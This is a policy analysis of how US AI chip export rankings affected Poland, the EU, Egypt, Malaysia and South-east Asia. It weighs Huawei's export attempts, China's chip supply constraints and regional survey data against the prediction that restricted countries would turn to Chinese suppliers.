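Polish industry experts warned in January 2025 that US chip export limits might push countries towards Chinese suppliers (Polish Radio, *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits*, 2025), and Microsoft made the same argument to the Trump administration. The argument was not very convincing for Poland and the Baltic states, which rely on the United States for protection against Russia. Small Wars Journal reports that Poland ranked first among American allies by the size of its arms contracts in the 2022–23 fiscal year. A Polish government that responded to the limits by putting Huawei chips in its data centres would have risked American protection as well as its chip supply.

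The EU had also been urging members since 2020 to limit high-risk suppliers in their 5G networks. Poland had not passed a law to do this, but members were generally moving away from Chinese equipment. Like India, Poland and its neighbours had few Chinese ties in AI to give up, so Washington had little more to gain by ranking them low.

Hungary had more room to hedge. Under Viktor Orbán it had attracted large Chinese battery and electric-car plants and kept closer relations with Beijing and Moscow than its neighbours did. Those ties predate the framework, so the ranking cannot have caused them. In AI computing, Hungary has since made similar choices to the rest of the region. It joined other countries in agreeing to buy computing time through the EU's gigafactory programme, for which the European Commission has preliminary hardware agreements with three American companies.

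### A purchase pledge for the whole bloc

In August 2025 the EU and the United States published the terms of a trade deal. According to the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and plans to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States". The United States will "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once the requirements are in place. The terms do not distinguish between member states, so they formally give Poland the equal treatment it had asked for.

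At the prices Juniewicz used to estimate smuggling through Malaysia, the pledged $40 billion would buy roughly 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Under the old limits, the country allocations of the 16 middle-tier EU members would have totalled 800,000.

Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025) read the framework as suggesting that the United States would not export the chips until the EU had tightened its safeguards. But BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement on most EU buyers at the time, so it would have needed a new rule to block the exports. *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that the deal did not guarantee supply or create a binding way to fund the purchases.

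The EU made the security commitment, which looks like alignment, in a deal that also capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent. The tariffs probably explain more of the concession than the chip ranking does, because they were a current threat and the ranking had been dropped three months earlier.

The EU joined Pax Silica as a bloc on 25 June 2026, and Estonia became an observer the same day. Several European governments had already moved ahead on their own, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards Washington, while France and others asked whether joining might limit the EU's freedom over export controls. The Commission replied that the declaration was not legally binding.

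### The gigafactories

The EU's largest response to its shortage of computing power is the AI gigafactory, a very large data centre that private companies build and run while governments promise to buy some of its capacity. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, invited bids for up to seven on 30 July 2026. Poland and the EU would each buy 17 per cent of the Polish site's capacity, and the operator would sell the rest. The Polish government has pledged €100 million for 2028 to 2033, with the EU matching it. The combined €200 million is less than a tenth of the €2.3 billion or more that the project might attract, so private investors would carry most of the risk.

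Poland's neighbours have joined in unevenly. Lithuania submitted a joint proposal with Poland and promised to buy computing power from the Polish site, and Czechia signed a cooperation agreement with Poland in September (Money.pl, *Chcą gigafabryki AI. Polska działa z Czechami*, 2026). Czechia's own bid has stalled in bureaucracy (Sedlák, *Sliby vs. realita*). Romania entered the race with a €4 billion project, according to Dumitrescu's *UE lansează competiția pentru șapte gigafabrici de inteligență artificială* (2026). In November EuroHPC extended one of its two deadlines to February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures.

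Officials rarely mention the American ranking when they explain these projects. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists competitiveness and technological independence as its aims. The ministries behind an earlier Polish-Baltic plan wanted to depend less on American and Chinese cloud companies, according to Central European Times' *Poland, Baltics plan EU-backed AI infrastructure hub*. The ranking may have added to that worry, but a few days before BIS announced it, Gawkowski had promised to make Poland a European leader in AI factories, the gigafactories' smaller predecessors.

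Membership of the joint purchasing scheme is also evidence against the ranking as a cause. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* names seven of the ten EU members that had been in the top tier and ten of the 17 that had been left out. If the ranking had driven governments to join, the second group should have joined at a higher rate.

The EU's chip policy began before the US ranked countries in January 2025. The first Chips Act dates from 2023. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, as SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026) describes. Neither proposal is likely to give Poland an alternative to Nvidia soon. Intel had suspended its plans for a Polish chip plant in September 2024, four months before the ranking.

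Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the gigafactories will therefore depend on American chips, and that only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion is committed. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*.

BIS named no EU country in November 2026, so a Polish operator can buy those chips without a licence. But renting roughly 1 per cent of Poland's planned capacity to Chinese companies would reach the new rule's threshold, even if the chips are no better than H100s.

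## Sales, usage and survey data on the turn to Chinese suppliers

Critics of the 2025 framework predicted that countries ranked below the top tier would turn to China. The country cases are poor tests of this prediction because Poland and India had little reason to buy Chinese AI chips whatever their rank, and American conditions kept Chinese equipment out of the Gulf data centres that house American chips. Data covering many countries offer a broader test, provided there are separate figures for chips, cloud services and AI models. A bank in Jakarta that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, for example, is still buying from American suppliers.

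### Huawei's attempts to sell chips abroad

Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reports that by late August 2026 Huawei had been trying to sell its Ascend chips abroad for more than a year without a single confirmed export. In 2025 it offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and South-east Asia, reportedly including Thailand. It offered only its second-best model because it was making too few of the better one, the 910C. Malaysia announced a project using Ascend chips in May 2025 and then withdrew the announcement.

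Huawei had more to offer in 2026, when it bid to build data centres for Egypt's government within 12 months. The bid included 1,408 chips from its new Ascend 950 series for training models and another 600 chips, either the same type or older, for running them. Stan estimates that all these chips together are equivalent to a few hundred top Nvidia processors. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping visited Cairo on 1 September.

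*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that soon after Xi left, Egypt announced its first large AI data centre, a 200-megawatt, $1 billion project built on Nvidia technology. At the prices Juniewicz used for smuggled servers, $1 billion would buy at most 55,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's bid comes to perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents, if Stan's comparison is with Nvidia's GB300. Egypt could still buy from Huawei.

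American exporters have needed licences to sell advanced AI chips to Egypt since 2023 because it is in group D:4. This makes Egypt close to the case the critics had in mind, a restricted country with a Chinese offer. But the offer seems to have brought Egypt more attention from Washington, which fits the prediction of negotiation better than the prediction of a turn to China.

Malaysia came closer to choosing Huawei. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). According to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026), it would be the first foreign government to openly prefer Chinese AI chips to American ones. Malaysia had not announced a supplier, and the number of chips was unclear (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion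 sovereign AI cloud*). The budget equals about 2 per cent of the data centre investment that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, so even a signed contract would leave the country's computing overwhelmingly American.

The timing weakens the critics' case, because BIS did not list Malaysia until November. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, according to one person familiar with the government's discussions, the government regarded the choice as purely commercial. Officials may have feared a listing, but if Malaysia signs with Huawei in 2027, it will be carrying out a plan that predates its ranking.

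Huawei is also seeking customers beyond countries with a grievance against Washington. Chen (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* that the company planned to launch its AI chips in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026. In June it was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick (2026) in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

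| Market | Huawei's approach | American licence needed at the time? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states, 2025 | Small numbers of its second-best chip | Yes | No confirmed sale |
| Thailand, 2025 | The same | No | No confirmed sale |
| Malaysia, May 2025 | Project announced by the government | No | Announcement withdrawn |
| Latin America, June 2026 | Under consideration | Not in Brazil | No confirmed sale |
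| Egypt, August 2026 | Bid with 2,008 chips | Yes | Nvidia-based data centre announced |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | 910C for a national project | No | No supplier announced |
| South Korea, late 2026 | Reported plan for a launch | No | No confirmed sale |

Huawei's seven approaches led to no confirmed sales, either in countries where Washington required licences or in countries where it did not. Seven approaches are too few to detect a small effect of rank in either direction.

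### The American warning about Ascend chips

A warning that BIS issued in May 2025 may partly explain Huawei's poor record. BIS presumed that Huawei had designed or produced its Ascend chips with American software, technology or equipment and without the necessary licence. US export law forbids people to deal in goods when they know that such a violation has occurred. On this reasoning, a Malaysian company could break American law by using a 910C in Malaysia, even if it bought the chip from a Chinese company.

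Stan notes that no government has publicly tested the claim. A company that also buys from Nvidia risks more than a fine, since BIS could cut off its American supplies. Because of the warning, Huawei's sales are a poor measure of how content governments are with their rank. A finance ministry might resent American quotas but still decide that an Ascend cluster is too risky.

The warning applies to buyers everywhere, so it cannot explain a difference between ranked and unranked countries. The critics will have better evidence if Huawei sells to several countries on the November list and to none of their neighbours.

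### Whether China has chips to spare

A country can turn to Huawei only if Huawei has chips to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed generous production figures for Huawei of 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, it estimated that the total computing power of Huawei's chips would equal only 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage would fall while Huawei's production grew fivefold, because Nvidia would be selling more and better chips.

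Epoch AI is even less optimistic about Huawei because of the company's limited supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. American controls keep the newest versions from Chinese chipmakers, so Huawei depends heavily on China's young memory industry. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times.

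Multiplying the two ratios gives a rough estimate of total output. In 2026 Nvidia would produce about 220 times as much computing power as Huawei (73 × 3), so Huawei's output would be roughly 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's. In 2028 Nvidia would produce 99 times as much (11 × 9), and Huawei's share would be about 1 per cent. Epoch AI adds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's that year.

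SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese factories. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could supply millions of Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, with at most 20,000 wafers a month, and it puts SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because SemiAnalysis was counting dies, and a die without fast memory is of little use for AI. How soon China's memory makers catch up will therefore matter more to a buyer in Jakarta than how many wafers SMIC can process.

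Prices and orders in China also point to a shortage. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, telling customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times the number of chips Huawei offered Egypt.

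Chinese companies have also kept asking for American chips. BIS approved licences for 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese firms between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The licence entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the number delivered may be much lower.

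The November rule may make Chinese chips even scarcer for buyers outside China. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, according to four people cited in Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). They said the rule threatens the computing power that the companies rent abroad, mostly in South-east Asia. The rule also gives Malaysia a reason to consider Huawei, but Huawei's largest customers would be supplied first.

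Sales of American chips to China, however, could help it compete abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200 chips delivered in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It warned that China could then build data centres around the world to compete with American ones. The 879,000 chips approved for sale are less than a third of that number.

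Huawei might export a few thousand chips despite the shortage at home, because Beijing is backing a campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad and a first foreign sale would be good advertising for the company. That would be enough for a ministry's own data centre but not to replace the American chips in Johor, and it is far less than the 50,000 H100-equivalents that the 2025 framework would have allocated to each middle-tier country.

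Buyers who want to train models have a further reason to hesitate over Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, the software for these chips is bug-prone and poorly documented, and even Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

### Renting computing power from China

A Chinese cloud company can serve foreign customers without exporting chips. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after launching it in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei designed the service to keep a training job running for 40 days and to recover from a failure within 10 minutes.

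Huawei had announced the timetable for the launch in September, although the launch itself came 11 days after BIS put the five new countries under licence. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a 1 billion yuan data centre in southern China, which uses the Ascend 950DT and caters to foreign customers, also began work around the middle of November. Its owners must have planned it long before anyone in Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok knew about the listing.

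Chinese state media have been promoting this trade for months. AI companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (China Daily, 2026) describes tokens produced on servers in China and sold to users overseas as a new kind of export. *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?* (富, 2026) makes a similar case for selling to South-east Asia, using a computing centre in Nanning, in southern China, as an example.

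These services suit a shop that wants product descriptions better than a government that wants control. Malaysia's 2 billion ringgit project is supposed to keep national data in the country, but customers who use a server in Nanning send their data to China. The services also run on the same scarce chips that Huawei's domestic customers are trying to buy.

Announcements of new services are weak evidence that customers use them. Huawei's overseas service had been on sale for five days by 5 December, and state media have an interest in describing demand as strong. Garcia Herrero's figures for data centres in South-east Asia do not show whether the region is turning to Chinese suppliers either, because the customers they cover are mostly Chinese companies.

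Counting announced agreements would misleadingly put China well ahead in the Gulf, where American companies supply almost all the advanced computing. Lee cites a tracker that found dozens of deals between Chinese technology companies and partners in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, and much of the activity involved surveillance and smart cities.

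### Chinese models on American chips

Many leading Chinese AI models are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the model's numerical weights for anyone to download. Users can run these models with standard software on a chip with enough memory, which doesn't have to be Chinese. A Malaysian university can therefore download a DeepSeek model and run it on Nvidia chips, with no Chinese company involved after the download.

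American chips are often the easier choice, since DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia hardware, according to The Straits Times. A country that adopts Chinese models may even buy more from Nvidia. CSIS expected middle-tier countries to build on free Chinese models, which they could do without importing any of Huawei's Ascend chips.

The layers may not stay separate. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that China wants to compete at every level, from chips to models to applications. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and support some training. If developers start to tune their models for Huawei's Ascend chips first, users abroad might find those chips or Huawei's cloud the cheapest way to run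 them. A government that chose a model would then also be choosing a chip supplier, perhaps without meaning to.

The use of open models is hard to count by country. A download site can record that someone downloaded a model, but that person may copy it to many machines, never open it, or run it in a data centre in another country. Companies that sell access to a model keep better records, but only for their own customers.

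Even a clear rise in the use of Chinese models in Malaysia could have several causes. Open models are free to download, while American companies' best models are closed, and in June 2026 Washington temporarily restricted foreign access to some of them. That restriction gave users a much more direct reason to switch to Chinese models than any limit on chips, which can make both Chinese and American models harder to run.

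### Opinion in South-east Asia

The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore, surveys South-east Asian opinion every year. Between 5 January and 20 February 2026 it questioned 2,008 people in all 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to The Thaiger's *Southeast Asia leans toward China over US, 2026 survey finds*. ISEAS questions officials, journalists, businesspeople and experts, as International Intrigue's *The State of Southeast Asia* explains. Because they are not a sample of the public, the survey is more useful for judging how governments might act than for judging how voters feel.

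The best-known question, as Asian Pacific Post's *Southeast Asia Tilts Toward China* paraphrases it, asks which power respondents would choose if ASEAN had to align with either the United States or China. In 2026, 52 per cent chose China.

| Survey | United States | China | American chip rules in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 61% | About 39% | Controls on China and Macau only |
| 2024 | 49.5% | 50.5% | Licences for Vietnam and other D-group countries since November 2023 |
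| 2025 | 52.3% | 47.7% | Three-tier framework announced in January, dropped in May |
| 2026 | 48% | 52% | As in 2024 |

Changes in support for the United States do not match the timing of the ranking. Support was not at its weakest in 2025, the year Washington put most of the region in the middle tier, and it did not recover after BIS dropped the framework. The largest fall came between 2023 and 2024, when the chip rules affected few countries in the region. The survey cannot rule out a small effect, though, because respondents in early 2025 may have known little about the framework.

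The 2026 majority for China, at 52 per cent, is also narrow. A random sample of 2,008 respondents would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, making that result hard to tell from an even split. ISEAS did not sample at random, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The 2024 survey also covered only ten countries, and ISEAS has since added Timor-Leste, where support for China is strong.

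Respondents gave other reasons for their unease. *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that more than half named American global leadership as their biggest geopolitical concern, which replaced China's aggressive behaviour at the top of the list. About 15 per cent thought the United States had the most economic influence in the region. Tariffs and President Trump's conduct could easily explain these answers. The survey report itself, *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, 2026), describes a region worried about economic unpredictability and determined to keep room for manoeuvre.

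The forced-choice question hides that most respondents would apparently rather hedge than pick either side. Asked how ASEAN should respond to the US-China rivalry, 55.2 per cent gave an answer that Malay Mail (2026) describes as favouring strategic autonomy. An official who would pick China if forced may still order Nvidia chips.

*Southeast Asian economies lean toward Beijing* (Yang, 2026) reports particularly strong support for China in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. These are the four South-east Asian countries that BIS put on its November list, nine months after the fieldwork ended. A researcher who compared listed with unlisted countries today would find that the listed ones lean towards China, and might wrongly conclude that the listing caused this.

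Surveys of companies would be more relevant, since companies place most orders for chips. McKinsey, Singapore's Economic Development Board and the news site Tech in Asia surveyed 330 firms in six South-east Asian markets in February. Nearly half had moved beyond trials of AI and were spending 11 to 40 per cent of their technology budgets on it, according to 富. These figures indicate how much computing power the region wants, but not whose chips the firms would buy if American ones became harder to get.

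ISEAS usually conducts its survey in January and February, so the next one would reach respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore a few weeks after their countries lost unrestricted access to AI chips. If support for the United States fell in those countries but held steady in the Philippines, which BIS did not list, the listing would be a plausible cause. Its effect would still be hard to separate from that of Nvidia's halt to server shipments.
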